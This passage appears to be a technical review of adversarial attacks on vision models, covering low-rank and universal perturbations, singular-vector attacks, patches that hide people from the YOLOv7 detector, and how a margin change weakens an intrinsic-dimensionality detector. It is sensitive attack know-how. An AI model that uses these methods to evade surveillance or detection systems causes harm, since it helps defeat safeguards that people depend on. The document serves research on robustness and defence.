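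Their attack uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step it finds the gradient's top singular vectors, $u_1$ and $v_1$, and mixes a multiple of $u_1v_1^\top$ into the perturbation. If the search starts at the original image, each channel of the perturbation has rank at most $t$ after $t$ steps, before clipping. The attacker doesn't have to choose the rank in advance because the budget leads to rank-one steps. Kazemi and colleagues report success rates comparable to those of standard attacks when the changes are imperceptible. With larger budgets the result looks like blur, which they suggest a viewer might mistake for an ordinary flaw in the picture.

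Savostianova and colleagues also compared their perturbed CIFAR-10 images informally by eye and found the perturbations from LoRa-PGD and ordinary PGD similarly hard to see, including at equal nuclear norm. They did not run a test with viewers.

### Running time and memory

LoRa-PGD took between 0.2% and 6% longer than ordinary PGD for a batch of 100 images on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Most of the time goes into running the network forwards and backwards, which both attacks do at every step. LoRa-PGD is faster than running ordinary PGD and then truncating the perturbation's rank, because the decomposition needed for truncation adds 2.3 to 2.5 seconds per ImageNet batch.

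Storing an $N$-by-$N$ channel as two factors of rank $r$ takes $2Nr$ numbers instead of $N^2$, so the saving disappears at half rank. Savostianova and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern, with stored perturbations taking up 12,002 kB for ordinary PGD, 2,254 kB for LoRa-PGD at 10% rank and 12,002 kB at 50%. (They give the number of images as 5,000, but the sizes fit 1,000 images at four bytes per number.) With the random start, LoRa-PGD matches ordinary PGD on the standard model only at 50% rank, where it saves no storage. With the transfer start, it does slightly better than ordinary PGD at 30% rank and still saves 37%.

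Liu and colleagues propose using the same factorisation to reduce memory use in adversarial training. For $B$ images of $m$ by $n$ pixels with $c$ channels, they count $3Bmnc$ stored numbers for ordinary PGD and $3B(m+n)rc$ for a version of rank $r$. For one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and $r = 22$, the low-rank version reduces the count by 80%, from 451,584 to 88,704.

The factor of 3 is hard to justify. It matches their count for the Adam optimiser, but neither PGD nor LoRa-PGD keeps Adam's two running averages. Counting the perturbation, its gradient and the perturbed image also gives three arrays, but only the perturbation shrinks in a low-rank attack. The network takes a complete image as input, and the backward pass produces a complete gradient before the attack can multiply it by the factors.

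The input is also a small part of what a network holds in memory. Training stores activations, the outputs of intermediate layers, for use in the backward pass. Adding up the layer sizes of a ResNet-50 gives about 11.1 million numbers per image for the convolution outputs alone. The table compares this with the two ways of counting the saving.

| Numbers per image | Ordinary PGD | Rank 22 | Saving |
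|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' count | 451,584 | 88,704 | 362,880 |
| Perturbation only | 150,528 | 29,568 | 120,960 |
| Convolution outputs of a ResNet-50 | 11.1 million | 11.1 million | none |

The realistic saving of 120,960 numbers is about 1% of the convolution outputs, and the larger count gives only about 3%. For a batch of 256 images at four bytes per number, the two savings are 124 MB and 372 MB. Liu and colleagues expect larger benefits with high-resolution images and long texts, but activations usually grow with the input too. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

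LoRA saves far more memory during fine-tuning because it removes the optimiser's running averages for billions of weights, and a perturbation has no comparable overhead. Low-rank factors are more useful for storing perturbations on disk, a use Savostianova and colleagues also mention. Storing the factors at rank 22 reduces a 32-bit ImageNet perturbation from 602 kB to 118 kB. However, a one-step sign perturbation needs only one bit per entry, or 19 kB, and adversarial training normally generates new perturbations as the weights change rather than reusing stored ones.

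### Later uses of the method

The 2024 paper recommends LoRa-PGD for adversarial training because of its speed and attack results, without training a model on it. The abstract of Savostianova's doctoral thesis, *Low-rank structures for robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), states that adversarial training with the attack improves robustness, but gives no figures.

An independent group found LoRa-PGD less effective on video. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) looked for a single perturbation that hides objects from the detector Mask R-CNN in every frame from a fixed camera. They ran LoRa-PGD at 10%, 50% and 100% of full rank with a nuclear-norm budget of 60. On the surveillance dataset PETS2009, 94%, 67% and 63% of the detection boxes remained, respectively. On footage of a street crossing, 48%, 41% and 34% remained.

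Lower-rank attacks were weaker on both datasets, the opposite of Savostianova and colleagues' result under a nuclear-norm budget. But the lower-rank perturbations were smaller. On PETS2009 the average nuclear norm was 39.6 at 10% rank, compared with 60.3 at full rank, and on the street footage it was 36.1 compared with 67.9. Results also varied widely between scenes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank.

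Jacob and colleagues also developed their own attack, which penalises the nuclear norm during the search instead of fixing the rank. One version keeps only the largest singular value, so by their formula each channel has rank one. It left 45% of the boxes on PETS2009, fewer than LoRa-PGD at any rank, and 42% on the street footage, where LoRa-PGD left fewer at half and full rank. On PETS2009 at least, rank alone cannot explain why LoRa-PGD did so poorly at 10% rank, since this attack produced a stronger perturbation of rank one. Jacob and colleagues chose its settings separately for each dataset and caution that its performance is sensitive to them.

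## Perturbation directions shared by many images

The same LoRA update applies to every example of a task, but LoRa-PGD computes new factors for each image. The success of LoRa-PGD therefore isn't evidence that images share directions. A closer counterpart to LoRA would be a small set of directions, found once, that makes a model misclassify most images, including ones the attacker has never seen. Researchers have looked for such directions since 2016, mostly in older convolutional networks.

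### One perturbation for most photographs

*Universal adversarial perturbations* showed that a single perturbation can fool an ImageNet classifier on most photographs. The algorithm goes through a set of training images and adds the current perturbation $v$ to each. If the classifier still gives its original answer, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that crosses the decision boundary. The algorithm adds this change to $v$ and projects the result back to within the allowed size. It repeats the pass until $v$ fools the classifier on the desired share of the set.

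The perturbations were computed from 10,000 training images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. On 50,000 validation images, they changed the predicted label in 77.8% to 93.7% of cases, depending on the network. The perturbation for VGG-19 also fooled five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

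A universal perturbation is much longer than one computed for a single image. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2,000 on the same pixel scale, a universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on about 85% of images. The paper reports that the smallest individual perturbation, multiplied by $\sqrt d$, is about 20,000 for most images. Since $d = 150{,}528$, the individual perturbation has a length of about 52, and the universal one is nearly 40 times as long. LoRA has no such disadvantage relative to full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning also learns one update for all examples.

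At this length, a perturbation only has to align slightly with each image's best direction to fool the model. If the boundary near an image is flat and 52 units away, a vector of length 2,000 crosses it once the cosine between the vector and the boundary's normal (the direction perpendicular to it) reaches 0.026. That is about ten times the typical cosine for a random vector, but the component along the normal still accounts for less than 0.1% of the vector's squared length. A perturbation can therefore have a high fooling rate even if the best directions differ greatly between images.

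### What the boundary normals share

The researchers based their claim of a low-dimensional subspace of boundary normals on CaffeNet, where the singular values of the stacked normals fell much faster than those of random unit vectors. They tested the subspace with a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. These leading directions evidently matter for new images too, since the vector fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images that they had not used for the decomposition, while random vectors from the whole input space fooled it on 10%.

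It is less clear that the 100 directions contain most of each normal. Suppose 100 images each have a gradient with a component of 2 along a shared direction and a component of 3 along a direction of their own, and all these directions are perpendicular to each other. The matrix of stacked gradients has one singular value of 20.2 and 99 singular values of 3. The spectrum drops sharply after the first value, but the shared direction holds only 4/13, or 31%, of each gradient's energy. The paper shows the decay as a curve and does not report what share of the energy the 100 directions hold.

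The share cannot be worked out from the 38% either. In a rough model where every boundary is flat and 52 units away, a random vector from the 100-dimensional subspace would fool about 40% of images if the normals lay entirely inside the subspace, and about 28% if only a fifth of their energy did. The model is too crude to estimate the share, because it predicts that random vectors from the whole input space would fool almost no images, when they fooled 10%.

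A shared subspace also doesn't guarantee a universal perturbation, because different images may need opposite signs along the same direction. In the sixteen-pixel classifier, all minimal perturbations lie on one line, but the two classes need opposite signs, so adding the same vector to every image can fool the classifier on only one class. In the flat model, a random vector likewise points away from the boundary for half of the images, so its fooling rate cannot exceed 50% on average.

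GoogLeNet assigned many of the perturbed images to a few dominant labels, which helps explain how universal perturbations do better. The researchers suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. If so, one direction could move many different images into those regions.

The other concerns curvature. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) report that the decision boundary is positively curved along directions that many images share, and prove that small universal perturbations exist when this holds. Suppose a class fills a disc of radius 1 and an image lies 0.9 above the centre. The nearest boundary point is 0.1 above the image, but moving the image more than 0.44 to the left or right also takes it out of the disc. A horizontal perturbation of that size therefore works with either sign, and it is perpendicular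 to the normal at the nearest boundary point.

A network also has more than one universal perturbation. Reshuffling the training images produced five for GoogLeNet, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1, so they do not all lie near a single line. They can still share a moderately small subspace, because random vectors in a 100-dimensional subspace typically have cosines of about this size.

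### Singular vectors of hidden layers

*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) computes a shared direction without using the decision boundary. Khrulkov and Oseledets choose a hidden layer and look for the perturbation that changes its output most across a batch of images. They reason that a large change in an early layer will probably change the predicted class too.

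Let $J_i(x)$ be the Jacobian of layer $i$, containing the derivatives of the layer's outputs, instead of the class scores, with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation $\varepsilon$, the output changes by about $J_i(x)\varepsilon$. Khrulkov and Oseledets maximise

$$\sum_j \|J_i(x_j)\,\varepsilon\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\varepsilon\|_p = L.$$

This is the same as stacking the Jacobians of all the images into one tall matrix $J$ and maximising $\|J\varepsilon\|_q$. The solution is called a $(p,q)$-singular vector. With $p = q = 2$ it is the ordinary leading right singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets set $p = \infty$ to limit the largest pixel change and mostly used $q = 10$, which gives more weight to the most strongly affected outputs.

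They find it with a generalised power method. For $p = \infty$, each round computes

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow L\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J^\top \psi_q(J\varepsilon)\big), \qquad \psi_q(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,|z|^{q-1},$$

with $\psi_q$ applied to each entry. Multiplying by $J$ shows which outputs the current perturbation changes, and multiplying by $J^\top$ turns this into a new direction in pixel space. By their estimate, storing the matrix for 64 images could take roughly 30 TB. Automatic differentiation computes both products without ever building it.

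The table compares their best result for each network with the earlier algorithm, both with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 and 50,000 validation images.

| Network | Earlier algorithm, 10,000 images | Singular vector, 64 images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 52% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 60% |
| ResNet-50 | not tested | 44% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | not tested |

With $q = 5$, the rate on VGG-19 settled at roughly 63%. The often-quoted figure of more than 60% with 64 images therefore applies to VGG-19, not to all three networks. The method's main advantage is that it needs few images. It reached 56% on VGG-19 with 16 images, and computing a perturbation from 32 images took about a minute on a GPU of the time. In the same setup, the earlier algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached roughly 20%.

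The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than the perturbations computed for those networks did (52% and 44%). Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all three networks detect edges in their early layers, and that a pattern resembling edges disrupts that detection.

The architecture also helps explain why images share these directions. The first convolution is linear, so its Jacobian before the activation function is the same for every image, and so are its singular vectors. The most effective layer in VGG-19 comes after only four convolutions and two pooling steps, so its Jacobian may still vary little between images. The row-space bound, which for class scores depends on the number of classes, does not constrain this layer because it has 401,408 outputs, more than the number of input entries.

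How strongly a perturbation disturbs a layer, as measured by the singular value, is a poor guide to its fooling rate. In VGG-19, the layer whose perturbation fooled the most images had a singular value of 785, while a later layer had a singular value of 3,064 but its perturbation fooled only 52% of images. The method uses only one singular vector, so it does not measure how many shared directions exist.

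*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method to perturbations that change only 5% of the pixels, and reports fooling rates above 50% using 256 images. The changed pixels are the same for every image, so the attack is easier to deploy than one that must be recomputed for each image.

### Power iteration at a single image

The power method also describes some attacks on individual images. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann show in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that in each PGD step, the forward pass determines a direction $u$ in the space of class scores and the backward pass computes $J^\top u$. If the attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed scores, $u$ points along $J\delta$, and repeated steps resemble power iteration on $J^\top J$.

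The toy Jacobian with rows $(1,0,2)$ and $(0,1,1)$ shows the effect. Its singular values are $\sqrt6$ and 1, with right singular vectors along $(2,1,5)$ and $(1,-2,0)$. Take $\delta_0 = (1,0,0)$ as the starting perturbation and leave out the rescaling, which doesn't affect the direction. The first round gives

$$J\delta_0 = (1,0), \qquad \delta_1 = J^\top(1,0) = (1,0,2),$$

and the next gives

$$J\delta_1 = (5,2), \qquad \delta_2 = J^\top(5,2) = (5,2,12).$$

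The share of squared length along $(2,1,5)$ rises from 13% to 96% after one round and 99.9% after two. Each round multiplies the component along a singular vector by the square of its singular value. That square is 6 for the leading direction and 1 for the weaker one. The component that changes neither score makes up two-thirds of the squared length at the start and disappears in the first round. If the leading singular values are close together, the attack needs many more rounds to separate their directions.

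Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training with such an attack is exactly equivalent to training that penalises the Jacobian's largest amplification. The proof requires the whole perturbation budget to fit inside one linear region of the network and the step size to tend to infinity. With an infinite step, each new direction completely replaces the old perturbation, as in the example. Ordinary PGD adds the step to the old perturbation, so the influence of a random start fades more slowly.

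The choice of loss matters even more. With cross-entropy and two classes, $u$ always points along $(-1,1)$ if the first class is correct. Every gradient in the toy model then points along $J_2 - J_1 = (-1,1,-1)$, which has only 40% of its squared length along the leading singular vector. Taking more steps does not change this as long as the Jacobian stays constant. Moving along the leading singular vector changes the scores most, but much of that change raises both scores equally and does not help reverse their order.

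The power-iteration account doesn't guarantee that every PGD attack finds the leading direction. But in experiments on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that ten-step attacks aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian up to the last hidden layer. Alignment was weaker for lower-ranked vectors and fell as the perturbation budget grew. An untrained random network did not show the same pattern.

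This result concerns directions that dominate at one image, because Roth and colleagues compute a separate Jacobian for each test image, and the leading vector may differ between images. In the example with 100 gradients, each image's leading direction is its own gradient, and any two of these have a cosine of only 0.31. The shared direction dominates only in the stacked gradients. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* gives a theorem explaining why the leading eigenvectors of such a stack can serve as universal perturbations.

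### When an attack needs the weaker directions

RisingAttacK, by Paniagua and colleagues, perturbs an image to control a model's top $K$ classes and their order. It uses singular vectors computed at that single image, and not only the leading ones. The method expresses the desired order as inequalities between linearised scores. It combines these inequalities with the derivatives of the scores in a matrix $A$, which the paper calls the adversarial Jacobian.

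Using all 1,000 ImageNet scores would take a lot of computation, so the method replaces them with a shorter list whose length depends on $K$. In the paper's example with $K = 20$, the list has 101 entries. The method then searches the span of $A$'s right singular vectors for the nearest image that satisfies the inequalities. It measures distance first from the current perturbed image, to reach the desired order quickly, and later from the original image, to shrink the perturbation.

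The best previous method, QuadAttacK by the same group, solves a similar problem for the features in the last hidden layer and then converts the solution into a change in pixels. The smallest change in features may not produce the smallest change in pixels. QuadAttacK also becomes much less effective above $K = 20$ when limited to about 30 steps. Paniagua and colleagues compared the two methods using five random seeds for each value of $K$. RisingAttacK also did better on the two vision transformers tested, ViT-B and DeiT-B.

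Why the weaker directions matter is easiest to see when an attack must change the scores by an exact amount $b$. If $b$ is achievable, the shortest perturbation is

$$\delta = \sum_i \frac{u_i^\top b}{\sigma_i}\,v_i,$$

where the sum includes only nonzero singular values. The division by $\sigma_i$ means that a weak direction needs a larger push to produce the same change. In the toy model, changing the scores by $(2,1)$ takes a perturbation of length 0.91 along the leading vector. Changing them by $(1,-2)$, an equally large change, takes one of length 2.24 entirely along the weaker vector. RisingAttacK has to satisfy inequalities and so has more freedom, but an attack on 30 ranks may well need many directions.

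Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also question the focus on leading directions. They studied how the internal changes caused by an attack on transformer-based vision-language models align with the singular vectors of intermediate linear layers. They argue that attacks can exploit the vectors with the smallest singular values, a route they say has been overlooked, and suggest that controlling these directions could complement limits on the largest singular values. These are singular vectors of individual layers, not of the Jacobian from image to output. A direction that one layer nearly suppresses can still matter if earlier layers easily produce changes along it or if later layers amplify it.

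### After adversarial training

Adversarial training seems to keep dominant directions at each image but make them less similar between images. Roth and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained models also align with the Jacobian's leading singular vectors. Around the test images, these models were closer to linear than standard models, up to about the perturbation budget used in training. The Jacobian should therefore change little between steps of an attack on such a model, and the attack's gradients should stay closer to the row space of the Jacobian at the original image.

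*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) stacks perturbations computed for individual images and finds that the singular values fall quickly for standard models and more slowly for adversarially trained ones. The paper concludes that the perturbations of adversarially trained models have no shared direction. The slower decay supports less sharing, but it doesn't rule out a shared subspace of moderate dimension.

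Training on universal perturbations themselves has a smaller effect. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, the researchers trained the VGG-F network for five more epochs (passes through the training data), adding one of ten precomputed universal perturbations to about half of the images. A newly computed universal perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After another round with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%. Evidently, the network either had other weaknesses shared across images that the training didn't cover, or developed new ones.

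In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) compared sensitive directions between models instead of between images. They predicted brain-scan responses to photographs from the features of 14 pre-trained networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. For each model, they took the singular vectors of the Jacobian of 50 predicted responses with respect to the pixels. The leading vectors of different standard models were nearly orthogonal, and their subspaces barely overlapped. The subspaces of the adversarially trained models overlapped more with one another, but only modestly with those of standard models.

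Part of this greater overlap may arise because the adversarially trained models were all ResNet-50s, while the standard models had various architectures. Also, the outputs were predicted brain responses rather than class scores, and the two may depend on different features.

The weak overlap between standard models is compatible with the transfer of universal perturbations from VGG-19 to other networks. A long universal perturbation needs only a small cosine with each image's normal, and an overlap near zero can still be well above chance in 150,000 dimensions. Combining many images may also remove directions specific to one image and model, leaving common patterns such as edges.

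### Tests on newer vision models

The main evidence for shared directions comes from CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, the VGG networks and early ResNets, all convolutional designs from 2015 or before. The decomposition of boundary normals covers only CaffeNet. Vision transformers process images with attention between patches, so the explanation based on early convolutional filters may apply less well to them.

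*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several recent studies that found limitations when universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks are applied to vision transformers. Its own method generates perturbations in real time for a 3D vision transformer that takes several views of a scene. RisingAttacK's results on ViT-B and DeiT-B show that singular vectors remain useful on transformers, but the method recomputes them for every image at every step, so the results leave open whether a transformer has a small set of directions that works for most images.

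## Counting the directions that fool a classifier

Tramèr and colleagues counted how many directions fool a model at one image, rather than looking for one direction that works on many images. For a digit classifier, they found an average of 44 orthogonal perturbations, although the row space has at most ten dimensions with ten classes. This is possible because a perturbation can fool the model while pointing mostly outside the row space.

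### The gradient-aligned construction

Tramèr and colleagues found far more orthogonal perturbations that fool a classifier when each one pointed only partly along the gradient. They also tried taking the gradient step first and then searching for the best perturbation perpendicular to it. This found an average of 1.00 successful directions, even with a second-order approximation of the loss. If the loss is linear, the search can't find a second direction, because moving perpendicular to the gradient doesn't change the loss.

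Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss and $\gamma$ the increase in loss that causes an error. Each perturbation $r_i$ has to satisfy

$$\|r_i\|_2 \leq \epsilon, \qquad r_i^\top g \geq \gamma.$$

For a perturbation that uses the whole budget, the unit direction $u_i = r_i/\epsilon$ must therefore have an overlap (inner product) with the normalised gradient $g/\|g\|_2$ of at least

$$a = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}.$$

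Suppose $k$ orthogonal directions meet this condition. By Pythagoras, the squares of their overlaps with a vector of length one add up to at most 1. Each square is at least $a^2$, so $ka^2 \leq 1$ and

$$k \leq \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

One can reach this limit, rounded down to a whole number $k$, as long as $k$ doesn't exceed the number of input entries. Rotating the coordinates can make the first $k$ entries of the normalised gradient equal to $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the rest zero. Each of the first $k$ coordinate axes then has an overlap of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the gradient, which is at least $a$. For $a = 0.5$, $k$ is 4 and the first four entries of the gradient are each 0.5, so the first four axes qualify.

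Tramèr and colleagues prove this result but then invert the formula for $a$. They also write that the number of directions grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with the budget, but the inequality implies the opposite. These mistakes probably do not affect their counts, because they tried several values of $\gamma$ and kept the one that produced the most misclassifications.

For a linear classifier, $\gamma/\|g\|_2$ is the length of the minimal perturbation, so $1/a^2$ is the square of the ratio of the budget to that length. A budget five times the minimal perturbation gives 25 orthogonal directions, even though every gradient lies on a single line. In the sixteen-pixel classifier, twice the minimum gave four directions, and four times the minimum gives sixteen, which span the input space.

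Each of the 25 directions has only 4% of its squared length along the gradient. The other 96% serves only to keep the directions orthogonal to each other, and rotating the whole set around the gradient produces another set that works equally well. The 25 directions are therefore not particular features of the classifier.

The directions also don't span a subspace of successful attacks, because reversing any of them lowers the loss. In a linear model, every combination with non-negative weights succeeds when rescaled to the full budget, but only about one in six succeeds if the signs are random. Tramèr and colleagues report that random perturbations from the span of their directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases. They don't describe the sampling, but such a high rate suggests they used non-negative weights, unless the network is far from linear.

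### The counts on digits and malware

The table gives results for two pairs of digit classifiers at an $\ell_2$ budget of 5. Tramèr and colleagues computed the directions on the first network of each pair and tested them on the second.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the first | Directions that also fool the second | Random mixtures that fool the first | Random mixtures that fool the second |
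|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The much-cited space of 25 shared dimensions thus belongs to the fully connected pair, while the convolutional pair shares about two.

The budget of 5 is large for these images. On a logistic regression model for the same digits, moving an image about 4 towards the nearest digit of another class changed the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues report a mean distance to the boundary of 1.64 along the gradient for a fully connected network, though not the one on which they counted directions. A linear classifier with its boundary at that distance would have $(5/1.64)^2 \approx 9$ orthogonal directions that fool it within the budget.

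The average count can be much higher than this because each image's count depends on the inverse square of its distance from the boundary. If half the images were 0.6 from the boundary and half were 2.68, the mean distance would still be 1.64, but the counts would be 69 and 3, with an average of 36. An image 0.35 from the boundary would have 204 directions, and the most vulnerable digits had over 200. A model with a single useful direction at each image could therefore produce counts of this size. To separate structure from spare budget, one would have to compare each image's count with the square of the ratio of the budget to that image's distance from the boundary.

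Perturbations also transfer more easily when they are longer than needed to cross the first network's decision boundary. Along the adversarial direction, the boundaries of two ordinary networks were 0.32 apart on average, and adversarially training the second network increased this distance to 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 goes past the first boundary by far more than either distance.

Adversarial perturbations also transfer because of the data. Tramèr and colleagues used no model to compute their attack on classifiers that tell 3s from 7s. They moved each image a distance of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. All three models evidently rely on that direction to some extent.

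Models that rely on different features need not share adversarial directions. In another test, two central pixels had the same sign in every image of a 7 and opposite signs in every image of a 3. A quadratic model could use this pattern, unlike a linear one. Both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other.

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked two networks that detect Android malware from 1,000 yes-or-no features. They grouped the most influential features into sets of at most ten, with no feature in more than one set, so the perturbations were orthogonal. On average, 42 sets fooled the first network, and 22 of these also fooled the second.

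### Principal components of collected perturbations

Other researchers collect perturbations and then measure how they vary, often with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average from a collection and finds the orthogonal directions, or components, in which the remainder varies most. Researchers usually report how many components account for 90% or 99% of the variance. A collection of $n$ perturbations has at most $n - 1$ components, so a small collection looks low-dimensional whatever the model.

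*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) studied attackers who compute a perturbation on a public model and hope that it fools a private one. It ran 11 attack algorithms on 24 public models, which gave 264 perturbations per image. Half the models were trained normally, and the rest were trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, $\ell_2$ perturbations or common image corruptions.

The researchers applied PCA to each group separately on three random CIFAR-10 images. For the models trained against $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ perturbations, about 15 components explained 90% of the variance, and the researchers call this "some evidence" of a low-dimensional subspace. Each of these groups has four models and so at most 44 perturbations. If those 44 were orthogonal and equally long, explaining 90% of the variance would take 39 components, so the perturbations are concentrated in fewer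 directions. But several attacks on the same model follow similar gradients and may produce near-copies, so the count of 15 depends on the variety of the attacks as well as on the models.

PCA also removes the direction that all perturbations in a group share, but cosine similarity captures it. Over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, the average cosine between two perturbations was 0.23 in the $\ell_\infty$ group and 0.24 in the $\ell_2$ group. A cosine of 0.23 means roughly a quarter of the perturbations' energy lies along their common average. For ordinary models the average was only 0.04, but that group has 12 models instead of four, and Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that their greater diversity may explain the difference.

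A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on PGD perturbations from just four public models was 88.6% accurate under the strongest of the 264 attacks, only 1.7 points below its accuracy under the attacks used in training. This would make sense if transferred perturbations occupy few directions, although the low cosines among ordinary models leave part of the success unexplained. A white-box PGD attack with enough steps still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, so the training protected it in the directions that transferred attacks tend to take but not in every harmful direction.

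### Changes inside the network

A perturbation that looks complicated in pixels might have a simpler effect inside the network. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) tested this on five convolutional ImageNet classifiers in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*. They subtracted the clean image's late-layer activations from the attacked image's and applied PCA to the differences across the layer's channels (the outputs of its filters). The attacks included PGD, Carlini-Wagner and adversarial patches, which are visible patterns pasted over part of an image. The table shows the share of components needed for two of the networks.

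| Network and channels | Attack | 90% of variance | 99% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 512 | PGD | 58.3% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-18, 512 | Carlini-Wagner | 52.8% | 87.7% |
| ResNet-18, 512 | Patch | 32.1% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50, 2,048 | PGD | 23.7% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50, 2,048 | Carlini-Wagner | 12.1% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-50, 2,048 | Patch | 7.6% | 27.1% |

Across all five networks, the share of components needed for 99% of the variance ranges from 27.1% to 91.5%. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that most of the information sits in a small subset of components. That fits patches on ResNet-50 but not PGD on ResNet-18, which needs about 300 of 512 components for 90% of the variance. For 99% under PGD, ResNet-50 needs more components than ResNet-18 (about 1,150 compared with 470), even though they are a smaller share of its total. The study gives no such figures for clean activations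 or random noise, so it's unclear whether attacks are unusually concentrated for these layers.

The share of variance is also a poor measure of what makes an attack work. Mikriukov and colleagues used a different method, non-negative matrix factorisation, to extract three components from the activation changes, then added each one separately to the clean activations. Usually one or two of the three could each move the prediction to the target class, though the shift had to be larger than with the full change. For a given target class, similar components appeared across attacks and original classes.

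The architecture makes this similarity likely, at least in ResNet-50. The analysed layer feeds into an average and then a single linear layer, so any rise in the "taxi" score has to come from movement along the weights for "taxi". A shared direction in this layer does not imply a shared direction in the pixels.

### Patches that hide people

*Eigenpatches* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2023) also studied patches, this time against an object detector, and measured their effect on the detector as well as their variance. It trained 375 patches that stop the detector YOLOv7 from finding the people who carry them, then rebuilt each patch from a limited number of principal components. It scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more objects correctly.

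The score was 0.73 without patches and 0.46 with the original ones. Patches rebuilt from 2, 8, 64 and 256 components lowered it to 0.63, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.51 respectively. Eight components produce more than half of the original drop, the next 56 add almost nothing, and 256 produce about four fifths. The patches seem to share a small part that does moderate damage, while the rest of their effect depends on details that differ between patches. Training probably made the patches more alike, because it penalised rough patterns and used the same settings for 175 of the 375.

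*Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same patches, compares PCA with two autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. The detector scored 0.57 with the original patches and 0.84 with plain grey ones. It scored 0.70 with patches rebuilt from 64 PCA components, and 0.73 and 0.72 with those rebuilt by the autoencoders. The researchers see no advantage in the autoencoders, but these used only two numbers per patch, compared with 64 for PCA. One autoencoder, which also received the group of training settings, often returned nearly the same patch for different originals, and its output still weakened the detector. A rebuilt patch can evidently work without resembling its original, so its effect on the detector is weak evidence that the method has captured the subspace of the original patches.

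### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the regions around adversarial examples have a higher dimension than those around normal images. Their measure uses the rate at which a ball fills up with neighbours as it grows. Doubling the radius doubles the number of evenly spread neighbours on a line, multiplies it by four on a plane and by $2^m$ in $m$ dimensions. From the distances $r_1 \leq \dots \leq r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, they estimate the dimension as

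$$-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

For a point whose three neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is 1.4. If the point moves a distance of 4 at right angles to the directions of all three neighbours, the distances become 4.1, 4.5 and 5.7, and the estimate rises to 5.4, although the neighbours have not moved. A high estimate may therefore just mean that a point lies away from its neighbours.

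Ma and colleagues took the neighbours of an adversarial example from normal images, so their estimate describes the example's position relative to the data, not the number of directions that fool the model. They measured distances between activations, and on CIFAR-10 normal and adversarial examples differed visibly only in the last, fully connected layers. Adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack stood out most clearly at the final output, where normal images and images with random noise had almost the same values.

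The measure detected attacks well in these tests. Ma and colleagues report an AUC of 98.94% for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image above a random unattacked one. When they added lowering the estimated dimension to the attack's goals, the modified attack failed on at least 95.7% of images.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, made the detector less effective without targeting it. They raised $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong class must outscore the correct one in the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of attacks at $\kappa = 0$ but 43% at $\kappa = 20$, even though they had trained it on attacks with the same $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, an adversarial example stops close to the decision boundary and so lies between the clusters of normal outputs,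 which would explain its high estimated dimensionality. A larger $\kappa$ pushes it into the cluster of the wrong class. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Ma and colleagues' detector also caught an iterative attack that continued well past the boundary.

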